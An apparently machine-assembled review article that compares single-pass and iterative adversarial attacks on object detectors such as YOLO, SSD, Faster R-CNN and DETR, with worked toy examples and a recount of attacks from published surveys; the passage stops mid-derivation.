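# Single-Pass and Iterative Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors

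## Object detectors, adversarial perturbations and the meanings of "single pass"

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "person" or "stop sign" and a score between 0 and 1. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes this list wrong. Most published attacks are iterative, meaning that the attacker repeatedly alters the image a little, runs a model on it and uses the result to choose the next alteration. A smaller group of attacks needs only one pass through a model, or none at the moment of attack. Researchers use "single-pass", "single-step" and "one-shot" for several quite different procedures of this kind.

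The number of passes matters because each one takes computing time, and because a backward pass through the victim (the detector under attack) requires its weights, which an outsider may not have.

### How a detector turns an image into boxes

A detector first computes feature maps, which are grids of numbers that summarise each part of the image. From these it predicts far more candidate boxes than there are objects. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes each candidate by the centre, width and height of its box, an objectness probability (how likely the box is to hold any object) and a list of class probabilities, one for each kind of object the model can recognise.

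The original YOLO detector, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes, which makes 98 candidates per image. Each box has a confidence value that reflects both the presence of an object and the accuracy of the box, and each cell has one set of probabilities for the 20 classes in the PASCAL VOC dataset. A box's final score for a class is its confidence multiplied by the cell's probability for that class, so a confidence of 0.8 and a probability of 0.9 for "dog" give a score of 0.72 for a dog in that box.

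Most candidates cover background, and several usually cover the same object. A confidence threshold discards the low scores. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates: it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the best box still left. Overlap here means intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If $M$ is the box just kept, $b_i$ another box with score $s_i$, and $N_t$ the overlap limit, the rule as *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of a detector that works without NMS, gives it is

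$$s_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}(M, b_i) < N_t \\ 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}(M, b_i) \ge N_t \end{cases}$$

Two 100-by-100-pixel boxes, one shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover together, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) set the IoU limit for non-maximum suppression (NMS) at 0.45, so its detector would delete the lower-scoring box. The smaller SSD model started from 8,732 candidate boxes, dropped those that scored below 0.01, applied NMS to each class separately and kept at most 200 detections.

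Because of these filters, an attacker who wants to hide a car has to push every candidate box that covers it below the confidence threshold. If only the best candidate is removed, it no longer suppresses its neighbours, so a slightly worse box may survive and the detector will still report the car. Inventing an object is easier in this respect, since raising one background candidate above the threshold is enough.

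Detectors differ in how they produce their candidates. Two-stage detectors propose regions first and then classify them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known one, in which a region proposal network scores roughly 20,000 reference boxes ("anchors") on an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels. NMS with an overlap limit of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 proposals, and at test time a second stage classifies and adjusts up to 300 of them. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes directly from the feature maps. DETR uses the transformer architecture, also found in language models, and needs neither anchors nor NMS. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) trained it to output a fixed number of predictions. Training matches each true object to exactly one prediction and assigns the rest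 to a "no object" class.

Newer YOLO models use the same idea. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose default output head returns at most 300 detections without NMS. An optional dense head makes 8,400 predictions, relies on NMS and is usually slightly more accurate. Some software environments cannot run a sorting operation that the default head needs, so models exported to them use the dense head instead. An attacker may therefore encounter the same trained model with or without NMS, depending on where it runs.

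### The loss, and what an attacker does with it

Training adjusts a detector's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Chow and colleagues write it as a sum:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{bbox}} + L_{\text{class}}$$

The loss terms cover an object's presence, box position and label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) lists binary cross-entropy for objectness, cross-entropy for the class and Smooth L1 distance for the coordinates as typical choices. The first YOLO, however, used squared errors throughout, while SSD and DETR have no separate objectness term and treat background as another class.

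An attacker can use the same loss but keep the weights fixed and change the pixels instead. A forward pass runs the image through the network, and the loss is calculated from the output. A backward pass then computes how the loss would change with each input pixel. The result is the input gradient, which most attacks on detectors depend on.

The loss is an imperfect guide to the final list of boxes because it applies to the candidates before the threshold and NMS. A perturbation can therefore raise the loss without changing the final boxes. In Faster R-CNN, the input gradients can also be incomplete. Ren and colleagues describe a training method, included in their released code, that treats the proposed boxes as fixed and ignores how their coordinates depend on the image. An attacker who computes input gradients with such code would miss that dependence too.

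### Accuracy, budget, access and outcome

Researchers often score an attack by how far it lowers the detector's mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a chosen level, commonly 0.5. Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but tends to reduce precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number per class.

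Papers define mAP differently. Chow and colleagues use the term for the mean over classes, while *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for a further average over several IoU levels. On the test images of COCO, a standard detection dataset, the larger SSD model scored 46.5% at an IoU level of 0.5 but 26.8% averaged over levels from 0.5 to 0.95. An attack that lowered the score by 20 points would leave 26.5% on the first measure and 6.8% on the second, so a reported drop is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

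The perturbation, $\delta$, is the difference between the altered image and the original. A perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, caps its size. Winter and colleagues describe the maximum norm as the most prevalent choice:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

No pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Ordinary digital images store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 allows each colour channel of each pixel to change by up to eight levels in either direction. Some attacks instead limit the overall Euclidean size of the perturbation ($L_2$) or the number of pixels that change ($L_0$). A comparison between a one-step and an iterative attack is fair only if both have the same budget under the same measure.

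A fair comparison also has to hold the attacker's access constant. A white-box attacker knows the victim's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the boxes and scores the detector returns. Grey-box access is partial, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. These labels are not always applied consistently. Nguyen and colleagues list an attack called EBAD as black-box, while Winter and colleagues at one point describe its setting as grey-box. An attacker who needs gradients but cannot get them from the victim can compute them on a surrogate, a different detector that the attacker controls. Success then depends on transfer, which is how well a perturbation computed on the surrogate works on the victim.

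A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier, which gives one label that is right or wrong. Chow and colleagues link four outcomes to the loss.

- In a vanishing attack the objects disappear from the output. The attacker lowers $L_{\text{obj}}(x', \varnothing)$, the objectness loss computed as though the image contained nothing.
- A fabrication attack fills the output with false objects. The formula is the same with the sign reversed: the attacker raises that loss.
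- Mislabelling leaves the boxes in place and changes the labels, for instance from "stop sign" to "umbrella". Here the attacker writes down the desired wrong answer and lowers the full loss for it.
- An untargeted attack accepts any error at all, and raises the full loss for the correct answer.

Both Nguyen and Winter also list attacks that slow a detector down by flooding NMS with invented boxes. This slowdown can occur only in detectors that use NMS.

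### One gradient step and many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\nabla_x L$ the input gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel moves up or down by the full budget. To make the model give a chosen answer $t$, the attacker computes the loss for $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Either way, the method needs a single round of back-propagation, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives as the reason for its speed.

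A made-up image of three pixels shows the whole calculation. Let the pixel values be $x = (0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.5)$, and let the detector have one candidate box with objectness probability $\sigma(z)$, where

$$z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3 - 0.2$$

and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The forward pass gives $z = 0.3$ and a probability of 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports an object.

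The attacker wants the box to vanish and so uses the loss for the answer "no object", $-\log(1-\sigma(z))$. The backward pass gives the gradient $\sigma(z) \cdot (2, -3, 1)$, or about $(1.15,\ -1.72,\ 0.57)$, with signs $(+, -, +)$. To lower this loss with a budget of 0.1, the attacker subtracts 0.1 from the first and third pixels and adds 0.1 to the second, which gives $x' = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.4)$. Now $z = -0.3$ and the probability is 0.43, so the detector no longer reports the box.

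No pixel changed by more than 0.1, but $z$ fell by 0.6 because the three contributions (0.2, 0.3 and 0.1) all lowered it. Goodfellow and colleagues base their explanation of adversarial examples on this adding up of small changes. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score can shift by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even if the budget $\epsilon$ stays fixed. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 input values, so a budget far below 0.1 can still change the score substantially.

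For a linear score, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation that the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens. One FGSM step with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Detectors are not linear overall, and the gradient at the original image describes how the score changes only near that image, so FGSM may miss the most damaging perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) treats FGSM as a method designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest perturbation that works.

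Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their work on robust classifiers. With the gradient taken at the current image $x^t$, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

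The step size $\alpha$ is usually smaller than the budget. $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the perturbation back into $S$ after each step. Under a maximum-norm budget, the projection clips each pixel, so one that started at 0.6 with a budget of 0.1 has to stay between 0.5 and 0.7. Mądry and colleagues also started from random points within the budget and repeated the search many times. FGSM is the special case of a single step the size of the budget, starting from the original image. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD has become the standard benchmark for testing defences, and the TOG attacks of Chow and colleagues apply the same update to the detection losses above.

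On the three-pixel image, four PGD steps of 0.025 end at the same point as the single large step, $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.4)$, because the signs of the gradient never change. The four steps require four forward and four backward passes instead of one of each. Starting from the same image with the same budget, smaller steps can do better than the single large one only if some signs flip along the way.

### Five procedures behind one name

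Attacks are easier to compare by computation if we count only the passes used to make the perturbation. The counts below therefore exclude the victim's single run on the finished image, which is the last step of every attack.

FGSM is the prototype of the single-step gradient attack, which uses one forward pass and one backward pass to compute a single change to the image. An attacker with white-box access runs both passes on the victim model. Otherwise, the attacker runs them on a surrogate, and the victim model receives only the finished image.

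In a generator attack, the attacker first trains a separate network to produce perturbations. This training repeatedly uses gradients from a detector. At attack time, the image goes through the trained network once, and the victim detector doesn't need to run. UEA, which Nguyen and colleagues classify as one-shot, trains its generator as part of a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other.

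A universal perturbation does not even need a generator. The attacker optimises one pattern in advance on a set of training images and later adds it, unchanged, to any image. Chow and colleagues include such a variant in TOG. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless list universal attacks, among them U-DOS, as iterative, evidently because of how the pattern is produced. Calling these attacks single-pass is also defensible if training is excluded and only the computation at the time of the attack is counted.

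"One-shot" can also mean a single attempt on the victim. Nguyen and colleagues call an attack one-shot if the adversary gets a single try at perturbing the image, and they include ZQA because it does not keep querying the victim to check whether it has succeeded. This definition does not limit the computation done beforehand, so an attacker could take a hundred PGD steps on one surrogate, or on several at once, and then send the victim one image. The attack would be one-shot under this definition even though the perturbation was computed iteratively.

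In the strictest sense, a single-pass attack is forward-only, meaning that it makes one forward pass through a detector and no backward pass through anything. The attacker must choose the perturbation from the boxes and scores and, with white-box access, the network's internal activations. In the three-pixel example, such an attacker could read off that $z = 0.3$ but could not tell from the score alone which pixels to raise and which to lower. Of the eight ways to move three pixels up or down by 0.1, two make the box vanish. Guessing is much less effective on larger inputs. For a linear score with 270,000 inputs and weights of similar magnitude, a random pattern of signs typically moves the score about one five-hundredth as far as the gradient's pattern does. In a linear model, an attacker who knew the weights could read the signs directly from them, but in a deep network the usual way to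 find the signs is a backward pass. Neither Nguyen's taxonomy of attacks nor Winter's has a category for forward-only attacks.

| Procedure | Passes through the victim | Passes through other models | Offline cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, white-box | 1 forward, 1 backward | None | None |
| One gradient step on a surrogate | None | 1 forward, 1 backward | Obtaining a surrogate |
| Trained generator | None | 1 forward, through the generator | Training, with many forward and backward passes through a detector |
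| Universal perturbation | None | None | Many forward and backward passes over a set of training images |
| One attempt after *k* steps on a surrogate | None | *k* forward, *k* backward for each surrogate | Obtaining one or more surrogates |
| Forward-only attack on the victim | 1 forward | None | None required |
| For comparison: PGD with *k* steps, white-box | *k* forward, *k* backward | None | None |

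In the term "single-pass detector", "single pass" describes how the detector processes an image, not how it is attacked. The same is true of the names SSD ("Single Shot MultiBox Detector") and YOLO ("you only look once"), and of Winter and colleagues' definition of a one-stage detector as one that predicts boxes and labels in a single pass. Ten steps of PGD against YOLO are an iterative attack on a one-stage detector, and one FGSM step against Faster R-CNN is a single-step attack on a two-stage detector. The number of stages also does not change the counts in the table, because a single forward pass runs through both stages of Faster R-CNN, which Ren and colleagues built as one network with shared layers.

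## What literature surveys count

Nguyen and colleagues sort attacks on detectors by several properties, including what they call frequency, which is whether an attack is one-shot or iterative. The main table of their survey, published in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in May 2025, lists 23 attacks from 2017 to 2023. They label 20 of these "iterative" and 3 "one-shot" (UEA, RAD and ZQA).

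Other surveys do not provide a count to check this against. Winter and colleagues' taxonomy has no such category. The *Review of adversarial examples for object detection* (2022) sorts 15 attacks by the area they change, the type of detector, the attacker's knowledge, the norm and the loss. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) divides patch attacks, which change one visible region instead of the whole image, into optimisation-based and generator-based methods. This differs from the division between single-pass and iterative attacks, because an iterative search can also use a generator.

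### Two of the three one-shot attacks iterate

UEA uses a trained generator, so it makes its perturbation in one pass. RAD does not. Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, start from the relevance map, a heat map of how much each pixel contributed to the detector's output. Different detectors have similar maps for the same image, so an attack that scrambles the map on a surrogate should also mislead detectors that the attacker cannot inspect. The update is

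$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\left(x_k - \alpha\,\frac{g(x_k)}{\|g(x_k)\|_1 / N}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the relevance map with respect to the image and $N$ is the number of values in the image. The division makes the average change per step equal to $\alpha$, and the clipping keeps every pixel within the budget. Chen and colleagues ran 10 iterations with $\alpha = 2$ and a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. In each iteration they averaged the gradient over several copies of the image with successively halved pixel values, so the attack takes more than ten backward passes per image.

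RAD presumably counts as one-shot because the victim sees only the finished image, but that was also true of the other attacks in that paper. Chen and colleagues ran DAG, an older attack that Nguyen and colleagues label iterative, on the same surrogate (YOLOv3) and against the same victims, with a default of 10 iterations for all attacks. On a Faster R-CNN victim with a clean mAP of 40.7%, DAG reduced mAP to 23.4% and RAD reduced it to 17.0%. RAD did better because of what it optimises and how it updates the image, and the experiment gives no reason to classify one attack as one-shot and the other as iterative.

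ZQA is a similar case. Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, attack systems that check whether the detected objects plausibly belong together. If an attacker turns a crosswalk into a boat, a nearby stop sign gives the attack away, so ZQA relabels several objects at once. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The attacker lists the objects in the image and chooses a false label for one of them.
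2. For the other objects, the attacker finds labels that occur together with the false one in the training data.
3. A precomputed table, which records how often PGD can turn each label into each other label, shows which of these changes are most likely to work.
4. The attacker runs PGD on a surrogate to carry out the plan and submits the result once.

The PGD stage used a step size of 2 and up to 50 iterations, with budgets from 10 to 50 on the 0–255 scale. A pixel therefore needs at least 5 steps to reach the smallest budget and 25 to reach the largest. When Cai and colleagues write that the attack works "in a single step", they mean a single submission to the victim. The attacker also has to fill the table offline, which has 400 cells for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, and fill it again for each surrogate and each budget.

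The ZQA experiment also measures the value of feedback from the victim rather than the value of extra gradient steps, because both attacks it compares built their images with multi-step PGD. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and a budget of 10, ZQA fooled the surrogate on 70.6% of 500 test images and three other detectors on 23% to 28%. A rival attack that could check the victim's output up to five times reached 85.2% on the surrogate and 36% to 46% on the others.

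Neither RAD nor ZQA gets feedback from the victim, so both labels follow from the survey's definition. But this definition makes the label depend on where the attack runs, since an attacker who computes a DAG perturbation on a surrogate gets no feedback from the victim either. *T-SEA* (2022) uses a more precise term, "transfer-based", for attacks that never query the target. RAD and ZQA are transfer-based attacks that optimise iteratively. If "one-shot" means computing an image's perturbation without repeated updates, only UEA qualifies, and the count falls from 3 of 23 to 1.

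### Universal perturbations raise the count

Three attacks in the table are universal: G-UAP, U-DOS and Phantom Sponges (listed under its first author, Shapira). TOG has a universal variant. Nguyen and colleagues label all four iterative because the attacker makes the pattern iteratively, although adding it to a new image requires no pass through any model. The table has a column for universality but none for the computation needed to attack one more image.

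The labels are also inconsistent about training. UEA counts as one-shot even though its generator needs many training updates before it can attack anything, while TransPatch, which trains a transformer to generate patches, counts as iterative.

The two surveys also disagree about which attacks are universal. Nguyen and colleagues describe two wearable or printable patches as specific to one image: one by Thys and colleagues and the "invisible cloak" by Yang and colleagues. Winter and colleagues list both as universal. That fits the patches' use better, because a printed patch stays the same from one camera frame to the next.

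The table below recounts the same 23 attacks under different definitions.

| What counts as single-pass | Attacks that qualify | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The survey's own "one-shot" label | UEA, RAD, ZQA | 3 |
| No repeated updates for the individual image, universal attacks excluded | UEA | 1 |
| No repeated updates at attack time, universal perturbations included | UEA, G-UAP, U-DOS, Phantom Sponges, TOG (universal variant) | 5 |
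| The same, with the two printable patches | The five above, Thys, Yang | 7 |
| One gradient step | None | 0 |
| One forward pass through a detector, no gradient | None | 0 |

The count depends as much on the choice of list as on the definition. Winter and colleagues' appendix covers 39 attacks, of which 13 are universal and two more have a universal form. Including UEA, 16 of the 39 (41%) need no refinement at attack time. Most of these are patches, and some still require a little computation for each image. T-SEA, for example, first runs a detector to find the objects on which to place its patch.

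Nguyen and colleagues count no attacks that use a single gradient step, partly because their survey lists attacks designed for detectors. FGSM, the simplest single-step attack, comes from image classification and serves as a baseline, so a count of newly proposed attacks leaves it out. Researchers do still run it on detectors. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), for example, includes it alongside PGD and BIM, an iterative version of FGSM.

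Some attacks fit neither the single-pass nor the iterative label. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) describes an attack on DETR that takes one small step and then refines the result over many steps. Nguyen and colleagues note, when discussing G-UAP, that attackers can also fine-tune a universal perturbation on an individual image.

### Why authors iterate

Several papers give reasons for their choice of attack, and most of these reasons come from work on classifiers. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) cites Kurakin and colleagues, who found iterative methods more effective than one-shot methods for image classification. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses FGSM, BIM and PGD because they are common benchmarks in classification. Cai and colleagues chose PGD for its simplicity and describe it as powerful. Nguyen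 and colleagues write that one-shot attacks "may be less effective" but usually save time and resources.

The stated reason for also keeping a single step in the attack on DETR is that the first step still has some effect if the iterative stage fails to find an effective perturbation.

*TransPatch* (2022) states that most earlier work on patches concentrated on attack performance and rarely considered training speed. *CAPGen* (2024) also describes existing methods as focused mainly on attack performance. Both papers propose faster ways to make patches, so this description favors their own methods. The *Review of adversarial examples for object detection* gives the claim some support by naming faster generation as a goal for future research.

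The other reasons are inferences from how researchers report results, and one concerns scoring. Winter and colleagues' appendix lists mAP or average precision as a metric for 25 of the 39 attacks and a success rate for 15, with four having both. It lists the number of queries for only one attack, PRFA, and the time needed to make the perturbation for none. It does list a time for Phantom Sponges, but that attack aims to slow the detector down, so the figure is presumably the detector's running time. Authors may well have reported timings elsewhere in their papers, which the appendix would not show. Still, if a paper's main result is the drop in mAP at a fixed budget, its authors can add iterations without lowering their score. Chen and colleagues' main comparison ranks ten attacks this way, with no column for time.

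More recent evaluations measure how long attacks take. Nguyen and colleagues report the time for each attack they run, and Winter and colleagues report averages of 17 to 84 seconds per image for the three image-specific attacks in their benchmark. Neither group combines time and damage into one score.

Another possible reason is that an attacker can make a patch once, print it and use it for months, so slow optimisation is only a small drawback. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes DPatch as iteratively trained, and according to Nguyen and colleagues it needs thousands of iterations. *AdvDenoise* (2024), however, argues that speed matters for patches too, because defences keep changing and speed often decides whether a cyber attack succeeds. This argument is strongest when a defender updates the detector often enough to make old patches useless.

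### Why published results cannot settle the question

A count of papers shows what researchers chose to develop and publish. Single-pass attacks could be rare because they work badly, because few people have tried to improve them, or because weak results stayed unpublished, and the count would look the same in each case. The entries are also not independent, because M. Salman Asif is an author of four of the 23 attacks (ADC, CAT, ZQA and EBAD). Nguyen and colleagues tested five attacks themselves, including runs limited to one query, but all five are labelled "iterative". They did not test UEA, RAD or ZQA.

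Winter and colleagues show that the effects reported in different papers are not comparable. Even authors who use the same datasets use them differently. The tests of OSFD, an attack that distorts a detector's internal features, used 2,000 images from VOC2012. Chen and colleagues used all 5,000 COCO validation images, and Cai and colleagues chose 500 images from each of two datasets, each containing two to six objects.

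"Success rate" also has several meanings. For EBAD, an attack succeeds if the chosen object receives the chosen wrong label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. ASC, which makes objects vanish, uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that varies with the detector. ZQA succeeds only if it produces the chosen label and passes the check for plausible combinations of objects. An attack's success rate under one of these rules is a poor guide to its success rate under another.

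The differences in budget matter most in comparisons of single-step and iterative attacks. In EBAD, $\epsilon$ limits the total change to any pixel, but in CAA (the attack that Nguyen and colleagues call CAT) it limits the change in each iteration. When Winter and colleagues ran CAA with $\epsilon = 10$, the largest change to a pixel averaged 43.5. If $\epsilon$ limits only each iteration, an iterative attack can make a much larger total change than a single-step attack with the same $\epsilon$, and any advantage it shows would come partly from that larger budget.

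Equal limits on the largest pixel change do not guarantee equally visible perturbations either. Winter and colleagues measured visibility with LPIPS, which compares two images using a neural network's internal features and is higher when they look more different. EBAD with a maximum change of 10 scored 0.11, while OSFD with a maximum change of 7 scored 0.17 to 0.20. Part of this gap may come from resizing, because OSFD changes the image size and Winter and colleagues restored the original size before computing LPIPS. Resizing can also change how much an attack reduces detection accuracy. Under AFOG, an attack on transformer-based detectors, DETR's mAP was 13.2% at the attack's own image size but 66.6% after the image was returned to its original size.

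Winter and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with common datasets, detectors and metrics. They selected recent, effective whole-image attacks with public code: OSFD, EBAD, CAA and Phantom Sponges. They left out TOG because its perturbations had much less effect on a different implementation of the same detector. EBAD repeatedly queries a model, CAA updates the image in iterations, and OSFD takes an average of 44 seconds per image, far too long for one forward and one backward pass. Only Phantom Sponges can count as single-pass, because it is a universal perturbation, so the benchmark gives no generation time for it. It aims to add false objects while preserving the real detections, so the smaller drop in mAP it causes is a poor measure of what universal perturbations can do. The benchmark contains no single-step gradient, generator or forward-only attacks.

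## The theoretical case for repeated steps

Theory gives two main reasons to expect repeated steps to work better than one. First, a network's loss is a curved function of the image, so the best direction for a very small change may be a poor direction for a larger one. Second, a detector has many candidate boxes for each object, and suppressing one can strengthen another, which a later step can then target.

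### When one step is enough

FGSM treats the loss as if it were linear near the image. If $g$ is the input gradient and $\delta$ the perturbation, the approximation is

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

Each pixel contributes its own term to the sum, so the attacker can choose each pixel's change separately. With a budget of $\epsilon$, the best choice for pixel $i$ is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ to the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, state the resulting guarantee that FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation if the gradient is constant everywhere within the budget. It is enough for the gradient's signs to stay constant, as they did in the three-pixel example of the first section.

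Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks come close to this condition because many of their components are chosen to behave almost linearly, which makes the networks easier to train. As evidence, they showed that the linear attack, which takes little compute, also works on deep networks. One FGSM step with a budget of 0.25 made a network that recognises handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the images. This result doesn't show that one step does the most damage possible within that budget.

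### What curvature changes

The linear approximation leaves out how the gradient changes as the pixels change. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where the Hessian matrix $H$ measures how much a change to one pixel alters the gradient at another.

Suppose that changing two pixels by $a$ and $b$ raises the loss by

$$2a + 0.5b - 15ab$$

and that the budget is 0.1. At the original image the gradient is $(2,\ 0.5)$, so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.1 and gains $0.2 + 0.05 - 0.15 = 0.10$. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ would have gained 0.30. PGD with steps of 0.02 finds this better answer. Its first two steps raise both pixels, but at $(0.04,\ 0.04)$ the gradient for $b$ is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, so PGD turns round and starts to lower $b$. It reaches $(0.1,\ -0.1)$ after nine steps and triples the gain of the single step.

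Both end points are corners of the permitted region, where every pixel has changed by the full budget. An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggests that PGD's advantage comes mainly from finding a better corner. They used attacks to train image classifiers to resist perturbations of up to 8/255. Under a strong attack, classifiers trained with ten-step PGD were 50.5% accurate. Accuracy was 50.6% when the researchers moved every finished PGD perturbation to a corner, and 0% when they trained with FGSM.

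How far a single step falls short of repeated steps depends on how curved the loss is. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there and is near 0 if the two gradients are almost unrelated. They tracked it while training a classifier on FGSM examples. For roughly the first 22 passes through the training data, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so extra steps gained almost nothing. Then alignment collapsed, and a single step became almost useless as an attack. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%.

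Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, examined the collapsed state more closely. They trained a classifier on FGSM steps of 8/255 and then tested it with FGSM steps of other sizes. A step of 2/255 lowered its accuracy sharply, but accuracy stayed high at 6/255. The larger step had passed over the damaging region and come out on the other side. They also derived how fast the gradient turns along a step. If $g$ is the gradient at the start, $v$ the direction of the step and $\alpha$ its size, then for small $\alpha$

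$$1 - \cos(g, g') \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left\|h_{\perp g}\right\|^2, \qquad h = \frac{Hv}{\|g\|}$$

where $g'$ is the gradient after the step and $h_{\perp g}$ is the part of $h$ at right angles to $g$. Halving the step cuts the misalignment to about a quarter, which is why an attack that recomputes the gradient after each small step can follow a curved loss.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear account more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. The paper found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction tends to cross more regions than a random direction does. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. This does falsify the strict version of the assumption,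 but crossing a boundary may change the gradient a lot or hardly at all. The ratio of 1.05 is better evidence of how much a single step loses, and it shows that the loss can be small.

These experiments used classifiers, and the dramatic failures of FGSM occurred in classifiers trained against it. Such training favors networks whose loss curves in a way that makes a single step fail. An ordinary detector hasn't been trained this way, so its loss may curve much less within the same perturbation budget.

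### Competing candidate boxes

Even without curvature, one step may fail on a model with several outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that in a linear classifier with many classes, usually no single perturbation aligns with the weights of every class. A detector has thousands of outputs. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes typically overlap a single object, and that any of the others may replace the best one if an attack removes only that box.

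An invented detector with two candidate boxes shows how this creates a need for repeated steps. The two boxes cover the same object, and the detector reports the object if either score is above 0:

$$z_1 = 1 - 12a, \qquad z_2 = 0.8 + 3a - 12b$$

The attacker can change two pixels by $a$ and $b$, each between −0.1 and 0.1. Raising $a$ lowers the first score but raises the second.

The first box initially has the highest score, 1. Its score depends only on $a$, so one full gradient step against it sets $a = 0.1$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. The first box's score drops to −0.2, but the second's rises to 1.1. The detector still reports the object, with a higher top score than before the attack.

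Now suppose the attacker takes steps of 0.02, each aimed at the box with the higher score. The first step lowers $z_1$ to 0.76 and raises $z_2$ to 0.86, so the next step targets the second box. That step raises $b$ but undoes the change to $a$, which returns $z_1$ to 1. The attack keeps alternating and progresses slowly. After ten steps the scores are 0.04 and 0.32, and after fifteen they are −0.2 and −0.1, so the object disappears.

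The attacker could have reached the same point in one step by attacking the sum of the scores, $1.8 - 9a - 12b$. Its gradient is negative for both pixels, so a full step to lower the sum sets both to 0.1.

| Attack on the two-box detector | Gradient steps | $a$ | $b$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Object reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Full step against the top box | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.1 | Yes |
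| Steps of 0.02 against whichever box is on top | 15 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | No |
| Full step against the sum of scores | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | No |

Part of the need for iteration therefore comes from the choice of loss. An attacker who targets only the top box has to keep checking which box has replaced it, whereas a loss that covers every box accounts for the replacement from the start. Both scores in the example are linear, so it leaves out curvature. In a real detector, a single step against the sum could still fail for the reasons in the previous section.

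A plain sum can also fail in a linear model. Change the scores to

$$z_1 = 0.2 - 4a, \qquad z_2 = 0.1 + 5a - 12b$$

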